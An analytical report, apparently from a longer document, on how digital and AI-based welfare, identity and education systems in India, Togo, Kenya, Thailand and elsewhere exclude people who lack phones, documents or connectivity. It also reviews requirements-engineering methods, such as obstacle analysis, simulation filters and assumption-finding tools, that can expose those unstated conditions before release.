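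Counts of individual users have a similar weakness, because a person may go online only occasionally or on someone else's phone. For a tutor, the useful measure would be how many people have a device and enough data for an hour of study. Data has also become more expensive to use. Roy and Roy cite reports that Bangladesh's supplementary duty on mobile data rose from 3 per cent in the 2016 financial year to 23 per cent in 2024.

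Bengali speakers face a further difficulty because language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and the usual methods of splitting text suit the Latin alphabet better than Bengali script. In an illustration by Roy and Roy, a five-token English phrase takes 13 tokens in Bengali, so the same meaning requires more computation. They also cite tests in which models did worse in Bengali than in English. The leading assistants can reply in Bengali, so Roy and Roy go too far in assuming that any general-purpose model will give its explanations in English. However, a child still needs an internet connection to use these assistants.

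Kenya's national platform, eCitizen, offers more than 22,000 government services, mostly in English. Amol and Wanzare (2026), in *AI for eGovernance*, spoke to 15 users and two support officers about four government services, including tax filing and student loans. They found that the platforms seem designed as if every user owned a smartphone.

One first-time applicant for a student loan had a smartphone, but found the mobile forms so long and complicated that she paid to use a computer at a cyber café. A tax support officer said that more than half of the tax site's traffic came from such cafés, where attendants explain the rules and sometimes get them wrong. Some taxpayers who should have claimed an exemption instead filed a return declaring no income. During the loan season, some students have lost their funding because of hurried typing in crowded cafés.

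The study is small, and the researchers chose people who were easy to reach and had used at least one of the services. It describes the obstacles these users met but cannot show how many Kenyans have never used one. National figures give only a rough idea. Amol and Wanzare cite smartphone penetration of 80.8 per cent, but such figures often count devices rather than owners, and some people own two. Agbeyangi and Lukose (2026), in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, report that Kenya has more than 100 phones per 100 residents but that only 48 per cent of its people were online in early 2025.

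### Offline models, voice and basic phones

Roy and Roy recommend designing AI tools to work offline first. The model would be stored on the learner's device, so a poor signal would not matter once they had downloaded it. Roy and Roy did not build or test a tutor.

The main obstacle is model size. Qwen3 32B has about 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 16 gigabytes. The phones in the pilot of India's nutrition app had 2 to 3 gigabytes of memory, so a model for them would have to be roughly a tenth of the size or smaller. Even at full size, Qwen3 32B was among the weakest models on L2-Bench, and its score was lowest for poorly equipped classrooms. Newer small models may do better, but developers need to test the version that will run on the phone, because results for a large online model do not show how well a smaller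 one will perform.

Voice could help people who cannot read. *Towards Model as a Library* (Fendji, 2026) describes a design for filling in forms by speech without a connection. Speakers of a language record each expected answer, such as the name of a crop, typically five to ten times. The device turns the recordings into lists of numbers and stores an average for each answer. When a farmer answers a question, the device compares her word with the stored averages and accepts the closest match if it is similar enough. Otherwise it rejects the answer.

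Fendji estimates that the software would need at most about 200 kilobytes and respond on an Android phone in 20 to 60 milliseconds. Both figures come from published results for similar software, and nobody has yet measured how accurately this design would recognise speech in the field. The software cannot produce a word that nobody recorded, but it can mistake one crop for another or reject a correct answer. It also cannot answer open questions, so it could record that a child has a fever but not advise the mother what to do.

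Participants in the Kenyan study suggested giving people without smartphones free access through USSD, the kind of text menu that people in Togo used to apply for cash aid. Amol and Wanzare did not test this, and in Togo more than a quarter of those who tried to register failed. Medical advice would be harder to fit into such a menu than a short application form. A USSD message holds at most 182 characters, so the longer reply about malaria would fill two or three screens. Another suggestion, a government chatbot like the one Kenya's tax authority runs on WhatsApp, would leave out most people without a smartphone.

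Organisations choosing an AI product could at least check for these conditions in advance. In *Next-Billion AI Index*, Rawat, He and colleagues (2026) propose rating products as weak, moderate or strong on ten dimensions that cover, for example, running costs and whether a product can work with local infrastructure. They tried out the index in interviews with eleven founders, developers and other practitioners, who found it useful. They have not yet shown that products with higher ratings reach more people.

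Paid helpers may reach people that none of these designs can. Rwanda's online government service already has a network of agents for citizens who struggle with computers. In Kenya, cyber café attendants do this work informally, so a good AI assistant on the café's computer might help taxpayers who have never owned a smartphone. The tax authority could test the idea by giving the assistant to a random selection of cafés and comparing how many returns are filed wrongly at cafés with and without it.

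## What the cases share and where they differ

In all six cases people went without something they needed, but the failures left very different amounts of evidence.

| Case | What had to be true | Who lacked it | Record of a failure | Who noticed | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jharkhand's ration shops | A card linked to Aadhaar, and a readable fingerprint or a phone | Mostly poorer households with unlinked cards | A failed attempt for a bad fingerprint; nothing for people with no linked number | Dealers, and economists who surveyed homes | On paper only |
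| India's nutrition programme | A current Aadhaar photograph, and the registered phone within reach | Women whose faces had changed or whose husbands had the phone | A failed match, and sometimes a deleted name | Anganwadi workers and journalists | Workers could skip the check until July 2025 |
| Identity documents | The national card in Uganda; usually a passport or driving licence in Britain and the United States | Up to a third of Ugandan adults; elsewhere, people with few official records | Probably nothing at a Ugandan health centre; a rejected application online | Health workers and human rights researchers in Uganda; providers in Britain | Rare: three of 47 British organisations accepted vouching |
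| Togo's cash programme | A phone, a voter card and a SIM card with recent activity | About half of rural people, who owned no phone | Nothing, unless the person tried to register | Researchers who compared registrations with voter rolls and surveys | None for people without phones |
| Thai eye clinics | Good light, a suitable camera and a fast connection | The clinics | A picture marked too poor to grade | Nurses, and the Google researchers who watched them | Review by specialists, which the team added during the study |
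| Language models | A laboratory nearby or a well-equipped classroom, as well as a device and data | People in poorly equipped places | None, since the answer looks complete | Usually only the user | The user can explain and ask again |

### How exclusion stays out of sight

In Togo, people without a phone could not dial the code to apply, so the programme's records of registrations, rejections and payments do not include them. People can be missing from records in the same way when they must pass a check to register. Scroll, an Indian news site, describes this in a small community of Birhor, an indigenous people of eastern India. Women there who could not complete the nutrition programme's face check stayed off its register, so they would not be recorded even as failed checks.

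The choice of what to count can also hide the people who are excluded. South First reported that a junior minister told India's parliament in the summer of 2026 that everyone registered in the nutrition programme was Aadhaar-verified. If people must pass the check to register, that statement would be true no matter how many had failed.

Counting attempts can be even more misleading. Two researchers from LibTech India, a group that studies welfare technology, argue in IDR, an Indian development magazine, that welfare systems measure success by authentication rates and updated dashboards. Suppose 100 people are entitled to grain at a shop, and the machine cannot read the fingerprints of ten of them. If those ten try three times each, the machine records 90 successes in 120 attempts, or 75 per cent. The next month they try once each, and the rate rises to 90 per cent. In the third month they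 stay at home, and the rate reaches 100 per cent, although the same 90 people got grain every month.

A person who fails a check can also be removed from the list. IDR describes an indigenous worker in Andhra Pradesh, whom it calls Rama Rao, who had not met the Aadhaar requirements for payment in the national rural jobs programme. Officials deleted his job card, and the programme's database listed him as dead, although he was still collecting his rations in person every month. A deletion like his lowers the number of workers in the programme with payment problems without solving the problem. An error in an Aadhaar record can disrupt several benefits at once, but correcting it does not update the other databases, so the person has to get each one corrected separately.

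Front-line workers hide other failures by covering the shortfalls themselves. At one nutrition centre in Bihar, the budget allows six rupees for an egg that costs eight, and 86 rupees for a litre of oil that costs 150, the Pulitzer Center reports. Workers there cut eggs in half, and some buy food with their own money. A worker who also feeds children missing from her list is stretching a budget that was already too small. In The News Minute's *Facial recognition on Poshan app*, workers said they used outdated government phones or their own, and that nobody reimbursed their mobile bills. The ministry says it provides phones and money for internet access. Both accounts may be true in different places, but the ministry's dashboard cannot show where each is true, because it counts a face match on a worker's own phone the same as any other.

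Governments may present exclusion as fraud prevention. On 22 September 2017, Jharkhand's government listed its cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its major achievements, according to Drèze, Khera and Somanchi. It had not told the cardholders, and three years later it still had not released the list of cancelled cards. Six days after the announcement, Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old whose family had lost its card, died after prolonged hunger. Most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, but cancelling a real household's card saved the state as much money as cancelling a fake one.

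### Why designers overlook what they have

These omissions may occur because people stop noticing equipment that works for them. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, studied a computer system meant to help about 1,400 biologists share research on a tiny worm. They interviewed and observed more than 100 of the biologists at 25 laboratories. Most interviewees praised the system, although most had never signed on to it.

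The designers had consulted biologists throughout. At conference demonstrations, users found the program easy to use, presumably because someone else had set up the machine. In their own laboratories, they first needed a suitable computer, often one running the Unix operating system, other programs, and some knowledge of how to transfer files. One student said a colleague had taken three months to get something to print. The designers took such skills for granted and had colleagues to ask when they got stuck.

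Star and Ruhleder concluded that whether something counts as infrastructure depends on who is using it. A cook uses the water supply without thinking about it, while a plumber's job is to work on it. Members of a group learn to take their shared tools for granted, but an outsider has to study them. People who rely on infrastructure usually notice it when it breaks.

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) adds social distance to this explanation. For the paper, five Google researchers interviewed 36 experts, including computer scientists, activists and lawyers, who had worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for at least ten years. Nearly all described the makers of AI as remote from the Indians they served. Several said that Indian AI engineers were largely men from privileged castes and classes.

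The study identifies the assumption that each record in a dataset corresponds to one person, which is so common that developers rarely state it. Phone sharing undermines this assumption in India, as it did in Togo. Door-to-door surveys also undermine it when a male head of household answers for a woman and the surveyor records his answers as hers.

Lending apps show how such records can mislead. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, popular apps judged borrowers partly by whether they called their parents every day and had more than 58 contacts stored. Respondents thought the developers had imagined middle-class men as their customers, although many studies of small loans show high repayment rates among women. One respondent had found women borrowing and repaying in the names of male relatives to avoid bias. A model trained on those loans would attribute the women's repayments to the men.

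These interviews are good evidence of how Indian systems fail, but weaker evidence of what designers know. The experts mostly described other people's work, and the study did not trace how the makers of any one system overlooked a particular condition.

Both explanations fit the ration shops fairly well. Jharkhand's officials planned for weak mobile signals, which they had probably all experienced, but did much less about unlinked ration cards. Few of them would have needed a ration card to buy food.

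The Togo case is harder to explain this way, because the researchers knew that many rural people had no phone and published the figures. The British government also knows that some people lack the documents its checks rely on.

India's nutrition ministry had several warnings before it made the face check compulsory in July 2025. An earlier app covered about 640,000 of the programme's centres between 2017 and 2020, and later official reports cited network problems, according to the Pulitzer Center. The face check's own pilot found problems with passwords and phones. In March 2025 M. Shanmugam, a member of parliament's upper house, objected that pregnant women had to come to the centres for face recognition, as recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Need to review the facial recognition system for issuing Take Home Ration* (2025).

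The idea that breakdowns reveal infrastructure also does not fit Togo, where the phone network worked and nothing broke when a person without a phone failed to apply. *Now You See It* (2021), an article in the philosophy of technology, criticises the idea by distinguishing what a technology was designed to do from the constant maintenance that keeps it working. People who do that maintenance have little chance to forget the infrastructure. Anganwadi workers knew their phones were old before the first face scan failed, and Thai nurses already knew that their screening rooms were dark.

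Ignorance can explain why a condition is missing from the first design, but not why it stays missing after workers and politicians have complained. Seth (2019) offers a better explanation for this in *Ethical Underpinnings in the Design and Management of ICT Projects*, using Aadhaar as one example. He argues that what project teams see after release often has little effect on the design, and that change becomes harder as a project grows, because of the cost and because some people come to benefit from the existing system.

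His contrasting example is Mobile Vaani, a voice-based community media service for rural India that his own organisation runs. Its small team noticed that volunteers mixed mainly with people of their own caste, class or gender, and began recruiting a more varied group. Google's researchers in Thailand likewise changed the rule for rejected pictures after watching nurses at work. Both teams were close enough to see the problem and had the power to change the system, whereas an anganwadi worker can see the problem but lacks that power.

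### Differences that change the remedy

The remedy depends much more on whether a person lacks what a check requires, or has it and the system misreads it, than on whether the check uses AI. Ugandan health centres turned patients away after staff asked for a card, with no software involved. A patient with no card needs either a card or permission to show something else, while a better camera or matching model may help a woman whose face scan fails.

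A wrong record needs a different repair. IDR describes a seventeen-year-old in Andhra Pradesh, whom it calls Ganesh. His Aadhaar card had his photograph but another person's name, father's name and date of birth, and a college refused to admit him. Officials would correct only one field at a time, so his grandmother, a daily-wage labourer, travelled repeatedly, once to a city about 120 kilometres away. The officials eventually demanded a notice in the official gazette, which the family could not afford. Ganesh needed someone with the authority to correct his record, and a more accurate scanner would not have helped him.

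The remedy also depends on how often people must pass the check. Suppose 5 in every 100 people fail a yearly check and each loses twelve monthly rations, for a total of 60. If the check were monthly instead, with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each time, the expected loss would still be 60 rations, but about 46 people would miss at least one (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46) and only about two would miss three or more.

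Staff could find the five people who fail the yearly check and help each of them once, but they cannot know in advance who will fail the monthly check, so every shop needs an override all year. In practice, the same people would often fail again, because worn fingerprints stay worn. Some would fail nearly every month and need a permanent exemption, while others would need only occasional help.

When shared equipment breaks, everyone who relies on it is affected. IDR reports that one faulty ration-shop device left nearly 400 residents of Bandaveedhi, a village in Andhra Pradesh, without rations. The problem was obvious, and a single repair would have solved it for the whole village. But local officials had no authority to bypass the device, and getting help from the state's technical staff took months. Personal phones fail one household at a time, so the failures are harder to notice and no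 single repair ends them. An anganwadi worker owns her phone, but when it breaks, everyone at her centre is affected. If the government requires the app, it should pay for the phone as it would for the centre's weighing scales.

Staff who can see a failure need the power to act and somewhere to report it. The nutrition programme has a helpline, but its records do not separate beneficiaries' complaints from workers', according to the Pulitzer Center. *Automating Exclusion* (Kishwar and Goyal, 2026) recommends that the government publish refusal rates and the outcomes of disputes. These figures would cover face scans and online identity checks, where each refusal happens at a definite moment. They would not include the people in Togo who never dialled the code, or the mother who closes a chatbot because she cannot follow its advice.

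### Whether overrides cure the problem

Letting staff override a refusal may end the exclusion, or it may only leave the decision to a clerk. Supporters of local discretion point out that front-line staff often know when a refusal is absurd. In the Indian systems IDR describes, village officials cannot override a failed fingerprint, and bank managers cannot reverse a payment rejected because of Aadhaar. Many of the experts Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed said that AI systems had removed the local staff marginalised Indians used to turn to for help. One said that people whose welfare stopped no longer knew whom to ask.

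Local staff can also abuse their discretion, and governments often automate because they distrust these workers. Some ration dealers in Jharkhand told customers that a fingerprint check had failed when it had passed, according to Drèze, Khera and Somanchi. If a paper register could override the machine, such a dealer could claim credit for the same ration on both, unless somebody compared the two records.

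Even an honest dealer will hesitate to use an override that costs him money. Drèze and colleagues give the example of Olasi, a widow who lives alone and whose fingerprints do not work. Her dealer used to give her rice anyway, but once the state began reconciling deliveries, her rice would have come out of his own stock.

A state could instead credit handwritten sales and check some of them. Let *v* be what a dealer gains from one false entry, *a* the share of entries that inspectors check, and *P* the penalty. Cheating loses him money on average if

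*a* × *P* > *v*

If a ration is worth 595 rupees, roughly the monthly entitlement in the Jharkhand study, and inspectors visit one household in twenty, the penalty must exceed 11,900 rupees to deter cheating. An honest dealer loses nothing by giving Olasi a ration. The scheme depends on households telling inspectors the truth about a dealer they will need next month, and on someone collecting the fines.

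Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny can improve how local staff use their discretion. Estimates of the share of grain that leaked in Jharkhand fell from 80–85 per cent in the 2000s to about 20 per cent in early 2017, in shops that did not yet have fingerprint machines. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi credit wider coverage, computerised records, social audits (in which villagers compare official accounts with what they received) and greater public awareness of entitlements. They argue that many of these reforms reduced both corruption and exclusion. The estimates come from different surveys and do not isolate the effect of each reform, but differences in method are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

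Another option is to give the clerk less to decide. In the ration shop imagined at the start, the specification ended with "otherwise it releases nothing". It could instead have the machine release the grain after a failed check and mark the household for a later visit. Some impostors would then receive a ration, though probably few in Jharkhand, where surveyors could confirm very few false households. The same rule would be far more dangerous for an online benefit, where a criminal with stolen details can submit thousands of applications. Kishwar and Goyal would go further for the nutrition programme, making face recognition optional and suspending the requirement wherever it excludes people in need.

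Permission to override is also of little use without supplies. Shyamla Devi, the anganwadi worker in Jharkhand, had food for no more than 30 of her 42 children, so permission to serve them all would not have enabled her to feed the rest.

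## Finding unstated conditions before a system is built

A team can look for unstated conditions before it has a system to test. Suppose a district wants to pay a winter grant to its 10,000 residents over 70, using codes sent by text message. The team can write down who must receive the grant, list what must be true for the money to arrive, ask who fails each condition, and estimate how many people meet them all.

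### The requirement and the conditions

The wording of a requirement determines whom the team will count. "The system shall pay every registered user within two days of a successful check" leaves out anyone who never registers or never passes the check, while "Every resident over 70 receives the grant by 1 December" includes them.

The team then follows one payment from start to finish and writes down what each step needs. It should do this from the resident's side as well as the computer's. For the text message, an engineer who follows the data might list only "the message service is running", but the resident also needs a phone that receives the message.

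| Step | What must be true | Who fails |
|---|---|---|
| The office finds her name | The list has her name and the right birth year | People without birth certificates, and those who moved recently |
| The system texts a code | The number on her record reaches a phone she can use | People who registered a relative's number or let a SIM card lapse |
| She reads the code | She can see and read the message, or trusts someone who can | People with poor sight, and people who never learned to read |
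| She takes it to a payment agent | She can travel, or can send someone | Housebound people who live alone |
| The agent pays her | The agent has cash and accepts her proof of identity | People in remote villages, and people with expired cards |

### Asking who fails

The last column comes from asking how each condition could be false. Requirements engineers call this *obstacle analysis*. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) sets out a formal version and argues that first drafts of goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal, such as the assumption that people using a meeting scheduler check their email regularly. *Generating obstacle conditions for requirements completeness* (Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues) likewise traces many missing requirements to a "natural inclination" to imagine that software and its surroundings will always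 behave as expected.

Let *G* be a goal and *Dom* the known facts about the setting. A statement *O* is an obstacle to *G* if

*O*, *Dom* ⊨ not *G*

and *O* does not contradict *Dom*. In other words, *O* would defeat the goal, and *O* could really happen. Take the goal that a resident reads her code within ten minutes. "Her registered phone is with her son in another town, and he is asleep" is an obstacle. "The system sent the code, but her record has no number" is not, if the system can send codes only to recorded numbers.

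A team can break an obstacle into its causes until it finds one it can do something about. Van Lamsweerde and Letier apply this method to London's computerised ambulance dispatch system, which failed twice in the autumn of 1992. One obstacle they consider is that an ambulance gets lost, which can happen when its crew doesn't know the streets. One remedy is to keep each ambulance within its own area of the city. The ambulance service had once followed this rule, dropped it in the system that failed, and restored it in the next design.

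Van Lamsweerde and Letier derived a list of obstacles that covered the problems reported in the 1992 failures, along with many that never occurred. This is encouraging, but they made the comparison years later, when accounts of the failures were already public, so it does not show that a team working in 1991 would have produced the same list.

The method includes several kinds of remedy. For the winter grant, the district could prevent an obstacle by giving people SIM cards, or let a postal worker rather than a phone confirm someone's identity. It could also fix the problem afterwards by visiting anyone who has not collected their money after two weeks.

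The district could instead weaken the goal to "every resident over 70 with a working phone receives the grant". This is the easiest remedy but also the most dangerous. In the ambulance example, weakening one goal means strengthening another: if "every ambulance sent out arrives" becomes "every ambulance sent out arrives unless it breaks down", the dispatchers must also ensure that every reported incident gets an ambulance that does not break down. By the same reasoning, the district may limit text messages to people with working phones only if it pays the other residents over 70 some other way.

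The analysis could go on forever, so the team needs to decide when to stop. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend searching exhaustively for obstacles to safety and security goals, and putting less effort into minor goals. They would stop breaking down an obstacle once the team can choose an adequate remedy. The district does not need to know every reason why a phone might be out of reach if a home visit would work in every case.

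### Counting the people who meet every condition

Suppose each of the five conditions holds for 95 per cent of the 10,000 residents and fails for the other 500. As in the ration shop, the number served depends on whether the conditions all fail for the same people.

| How the failures overlap | Residents paid |
|---|---|
| The same 500 people fail all five conditions | 9,500 |
| Failures are independent (10,000 × 0.95⁵) | About 7,738 |
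| Nobody fails more than one condition | 7,500 |

In general, the share who meet every condition can be no larger than the share who meet the hardest one. It can be no smaller than

1 − (sum of the shares who fail each condition)

or zero, if that sum is more than 1. Five separate figures of 95 per cent are therefore compatible with 500 people going without the grant or with 2,500.

National percentages cannot narrow this range because each describes a single condition, so they don't show which people fail two. That overlap also affects which remedy will work. In each of the two invented villages below, 80 of 100 older residents have a usable phone and 80 have a correct record.

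| | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and correct record | 80 | 60 |
| Phone only | 0 | 20 |
| Correct record only | 0 | 20 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 |
| **Served if the grant needs both** | **80** | **60** |
| **Served if either is enough** | **80** | **100** |

Requiring both excludes more people in Village B, but accepting either one would serve everybody there. In Village A the same change would help nobody, and the remaining 20 people would need a different route. A planner with only the two percentages could not tell which village she was dealing with.

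Household-level data can settle the question, because each row holds all the answers for one household. An analyst scores each entitled person in the survey 1 if they meet every condition and 0 if they fail any. The average score estimates the share who would be served. If the true share were 77 per cent, a simple random sample of 1,000 people would usually come within about 2.6 percentage points of it. Surveys that visit a few villages and interview many people in each are less precise, but most would still improve on a range of 20 points.

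The survey has to reach people without phones, so interviewers must go to their homes. It should also ask about the older person, not just the household. Few general surveys are likely to ask whether the phone number on an official record still works, so the team may have to add that question or check a sample of records. In Togo, researchers had to combine several sources that disagreed to estimate how many people were excluded at each step.

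Software engineers already do a similar calculation. *Experiential probabilistic assessment of cloud services* (2020) describes estimating how likely each obstacle is, combining the estimates to find how often the main goal will be met, and comparing the result with a required level. The district could do the same, but it should set a required level for separate groups as well as for everyone. If 300 of the 10,000 residents are bedridden and none of them gets paid, the overall rate falls by only three percentage points.

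### A test filter that can hide excluded people

For systems that learn from data, a team can also search for failures in simulation. Bennaceur and colleagues propose a framework for this called REAL, short for "Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail", and demonstrate it on automatic braking. It has three stages, which the team repeats:

1. **Find failures.** Engineers write a grammar, a set of rules for combining actors, surroundings and behaviour into scenarios. A program generates scenarios and favours those in which the car brakes too late, hits someone or brakes for no reason.
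2. **Analyse them.** The team groups similar failures and names the obstacle behind each group.
3. **Respond.** The team changes the system, makes the requirement more precise, or states more clearly the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

In the simulations, a standard detector consistently missed children because they look small to the camera. In the scenarios that had failed, further training on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians cut the collision rate from 100 per cent to zero in normal weather. Leaving the detector unchanged but making the car start braking at 30 per cent confidence reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs.

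REAL does not pass on every failure for analysis. If θ stands for the settings of a scenario, a failure counts only when

*D*(θ), *S* ⊭ *R* and Φ(*D*(θ)) = true

The left-hand part means that the system breaks its requirement in that scenario. Φ checks whether the scenario is physically plausible, within safety limits and inside the operating conditions the developers have chosen to cover. Failures in scenarios that fail any of these checks are "spurious" in the framework's terms, and the team sets them aside. This makes sense for a simulated pedestrian who walks through a wall, since carmakers should not spend time on impossible scenarios.

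Filtering by chosen operating conditions can hide people whom a public benefit fails to reach. If the grant's designers specify "the recipient has a working phone", the filter discards every failure involving someone without one. Suppose they simulate 1,000 residents, of whom 150 have no phone and 34 of the rest miss the grant for other reasons. The grant fails to reach 184 people, or 18.4 per cent. After filtering, the report shows 34 failures among 850 people, or 4 per cent, because it leaves the 150 people without phones out of both the failures and the total.

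Bennaceur and colleagues' own treatment of children suggests how to amend the filter. They counted the missed children as valid failures, since children do cross roads, however hard they are to detect. People without phones are entitled to the grant in the same way. For a public service, the filter should therefore ask only two questions:

Φ(θ) = the situation is possible **and** the person is entitled

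The programme's legal rules determine who is entitled to the benefit. The filter should not mention a device, document, connection or record unless those rules require it. The team could still restrict text messages to people with phones, but it would have to record how many entitled people the restriction excludes and how else it will serve them.

Even the amended filter can catch only failures that the grammar can produce. If a simulated resident has an age and an address but no setting for phone ownership, no scenario will include a person without a phone. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim completeness, and they treat the grammar as a draft that engineers should keep extending. Their evaluation used one simulated car and no actual stakeholders, so it provides no evidence that officials designing a benefit would add the right settings.

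### Software that reads requirements

HiddenLens, the tool that Singh and colleagues built, looks for hidden assumptions in the text of requirements. It works in six steps:

1. BERT, an older language model, scores each word by how widely the model spreads its attention when processing it. The tool flags words that score above 60 per cent of the sentence's highest score, on the theory that they are vague.
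2. A larger language model states what each flagged word takes for granted, what could go wrong, and a question for the analyst.
3. A classifier sorts the assumptions into six categories: performance, security, scalability, usability, reliability and domain.
4. The larger model suggests three to five answers to each question.
5. A human analyst picks an answer, writes a different one, or asks for the question in plainer English.
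6. The program puts the answer into the requirement in place of the vague word.

"Doctors can view and update patient records quickly", for example, becomes a promise to display a record within 200 milliseconds under normal load.

Singh and colleagues tested the tool on part of a collection of 312 requirements with 847 labelled assumptions, and report an F1 score of 0.79. *F1* combines *precision*, the share of the tool's findings that match a labelled assumption, and *recall*, the share of labelled assumptions that the tool finds.

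F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

HiddenLens had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.78. It scored well above a list of vague keywords (0.46) and a language model given no examples or special preparation (0.62).

The score comes from a small test set of about 47 requirements, 15 per cent of the collection. A finding counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a label. Singh and colleagues say they labelled the requirements manually, but the procedure they describe sends each requirement to a language model and saves the assumptions it returns. The score may therefore largely measure how closely one language model's output matches another's. If both outputs omit the possibility that a patient has no phone, the score does not fall.

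None of the six categories clearly covers a missing document or phone. "Usability" includes device types, which might prompt a question about old phones, but its example concerns users' skill. "Domain" covers regulations and links to other systems, so it might include a missing birth certificate, though the classifier was least accurate on that category.

HiddenLens starts by identifying vague words, which is a bigger obstacle than the categories because a sentence about sending a code to a registered mobile number has none. The tool would still flag something, since its threshold depends on the sentence's own highest score. If it flagged "registered", the larger model might generate a useful question, but the published examples do not include such a sentence.

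In one of those examples, a hospital system must respond "immediately" in emergencies. The model identified "reliable network availability" as an assumption behind this requirement, but the question it generated for the analyst covered only response times and which channels should carry the alert. In a longer example, the rewritten requirement is more precise, but it sends alerts "via pager and in-app alert", so staff now need a pager and a phone with the app.

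A team could adapt such a tool by adding a category for access and checking every requirement, even the clearly worded ones. In the prompt, the team would ask which documents, devices, connections, records and equipment a person needs, and which eligible people lack them. The result would be a list of possible unstated conditions for the team to investigate.

Software is better at finding assumptions that somebody has already written down. Yang, Liang and Ma (2024), in *An exploratory study on automatic identification of assumptions*, trained a small language model to spot assumptions in developers' messages and code changes for TensorFlow and Keras, two widely used toolkits for building AI. The model's F1 score was 0.958, which can't be compared with a score for working out unstated assumptions because the tasks are different. A similar model could still help a team search the complaints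 and technical notes from an earlier system, such as the reports of network problems with India's first nutrition app.

### Why practitioners leave assumptions alone

People who build AI systems often know they are making assumptions but do not examine them. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners, including engineers, data scientists and managers, for about an hour each. They also asked the practitioners to look for assumptions in passages from the published documentation of three language models.

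Some interviewees regarded the most basic assumptions as givens, without which there would be no project. One developer compared them to axioms. These assumptions tended to become requirements approved by someone in authority, or limitations that the team mentioned but did not address. Other interviewees tied their assumptions to particular data or model choices, which made them easier to examine, but a scientist in this group said there was no time to check everything.

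Most practitioners looked closely at an assumption only after something surprised them. A technical lead described taking some features of the data for granted, building a model, and going back to question those features when the results were unexpectedly good. This habit can catch a faulty column in a dataset, but it works badly for assumptions about infrastructure, because people missing from the data cause no surprising results.

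Interviewees also kept poor records of their assumptions. They noted them in change logs, business documents or meetings, with no agreed format, and forgot the ones they did not write down at once. One technical lead rewrote their own notes as short, clear statements and later could not remember what the statements meant. A few organisations used "assumption trackers", but these mostly recorded a brief description and the person responsible, with little about why the team had made the assumption. Responsibility was also divided. One data scientist treated the safety reports that accompany language models as "terms and conditions".

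The study explains how assumptions persist in organisations but cannot show how common each habit is. The interviewees answered an open call on Slack and LinkedIn, and 18 of the 22 were in the Global North. None of the findings directly concerns a ration shop or a welfare office.

Mothilal and colleagues recommend writing an assumption down as a reason for believing that some action will achieve a stated target. They distinguish assumptions about what the target means, whether the action is appropriate, and whether it will work. For the winter grant, the team might write:

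- **Target:** every resident over 70 receives the grant by 1 December.
- **Meaning:** "every resident" means everyone on the district's list.
- **Appropriateness:** a text message is better than a visit because it costs less.
- **Whether it will work:** the registered number reaches the resident.

The meaning and the last line are both false for some people, and a team can now apply obstacle analysis to each. Mothilal and colleagues have not yet tested whether teams that use the format find more assumptions. For a public benefit, it would also make sense to record the estimated number of people who fail each condition, the source of the estimate, and the date of its next check.

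### What nobody on the team knows

All of this is open to the objection that people cannot list what they do not know. Van Lamsweerde and Letier concede the point in their definition of a complete list. Obstacles *O₁* to *Oₙ* are complete for a goal *G* if

not *O₁*, …, not *Oₙ*, *Dom* ⊨ *G*

so that the goal is certain to be met when none of them occurs. But *Dom* holds only what the team believes about the world. They illustrate this with an example based on a real aircraft incident. Software allowed pilots to reverse the engines' thrust only when the wheels were turning, on the assumption that a plane moving along a runway has turning wheels. An engineer might think of wheels that are jammed or still folded away and consider the list complete. On a wet runway, however, a plane can slide on a film of water without its wheels turning.

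Such gaps are common enough that researchers study them. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of 75 papers, found recurring difficulties in acquiring this kind of knowledge and keeping it up to date. Krentsel and colleagues add that the people who commission a system do not know everything they want from it either. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid one.

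People outside the design team often know the missing facts, as India's anganwadi workers and Thailand's clinic nurses did. The team can learn such facts before it builds anything by asking residents and front-line workers to help list the system's unstated conditions.

Consultation does not guarantee success, though. The biologists' research system that Star and Ruhleder studied failed despite it. These cases show that affected people had useful knowledge, but not that a meeting would have brought it out or that officials would have acted on it. Researchers could test consultation more directly by having one group of designers list conditions alone and another list them with residents, then comparing both lists with the failures that later occur.

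How the team asks probably matters. Krentsel and colleagues point out that people can often judge a concrete case more easily than they can state a general rule. So interviewers should ask a 74-year-old woman when she last received a code by text, whose phone it came to and who read it to her, rather than what the system assumes. They should find people by visiting homes, because a text invitation would miss those who matter most. They should also see some people alone, since a mother may not want to complain in front of the son who keeps her phone.

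A team can even estimate how many conditions it has missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. If two groups make lists without consulting each other, then

estimated total = (length of list 1 × length of list 2) ÷ number of items on both

Suppose the designers list 12 conditions, the residents list 15, and 6 appear on both. The estimated total is 30 (12 × 15 ÷ 6). The two lists together contain 21 different conditions, so about 9 remain to be found. The estimate assumes that the groups work independently and that every condition is equally easy to notice. Obvious conditions usually appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, but a small overlap is still a good reason to keep asking.

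The district needs a remedy for conditions that both groups miss. On 1 December, it could compare its list of residents over 70 with its payment records and send someone to visit everyone who has not been paid, even if no one knows why. People missing from the list would not get a visit, so the visitor should also ask in each street whether any other older people live there.

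## Field tests and conditions for release

Once the district has built its winter-grant system, it can try the system on residents before anyone's money depends on it. The organisers need to choose those residents without using the system, since an invitation by app or text message would reach only people with working phones.

### Who takes part, and with what equipment

The district's list of residents over 70 is a better starting point. Interviewers can draw names from it at random and visit each person at home, whether or not that person has tried to register. The economists in Jharkhand did this with the state's list of ration cards, though that list omitted poor households that had no card.

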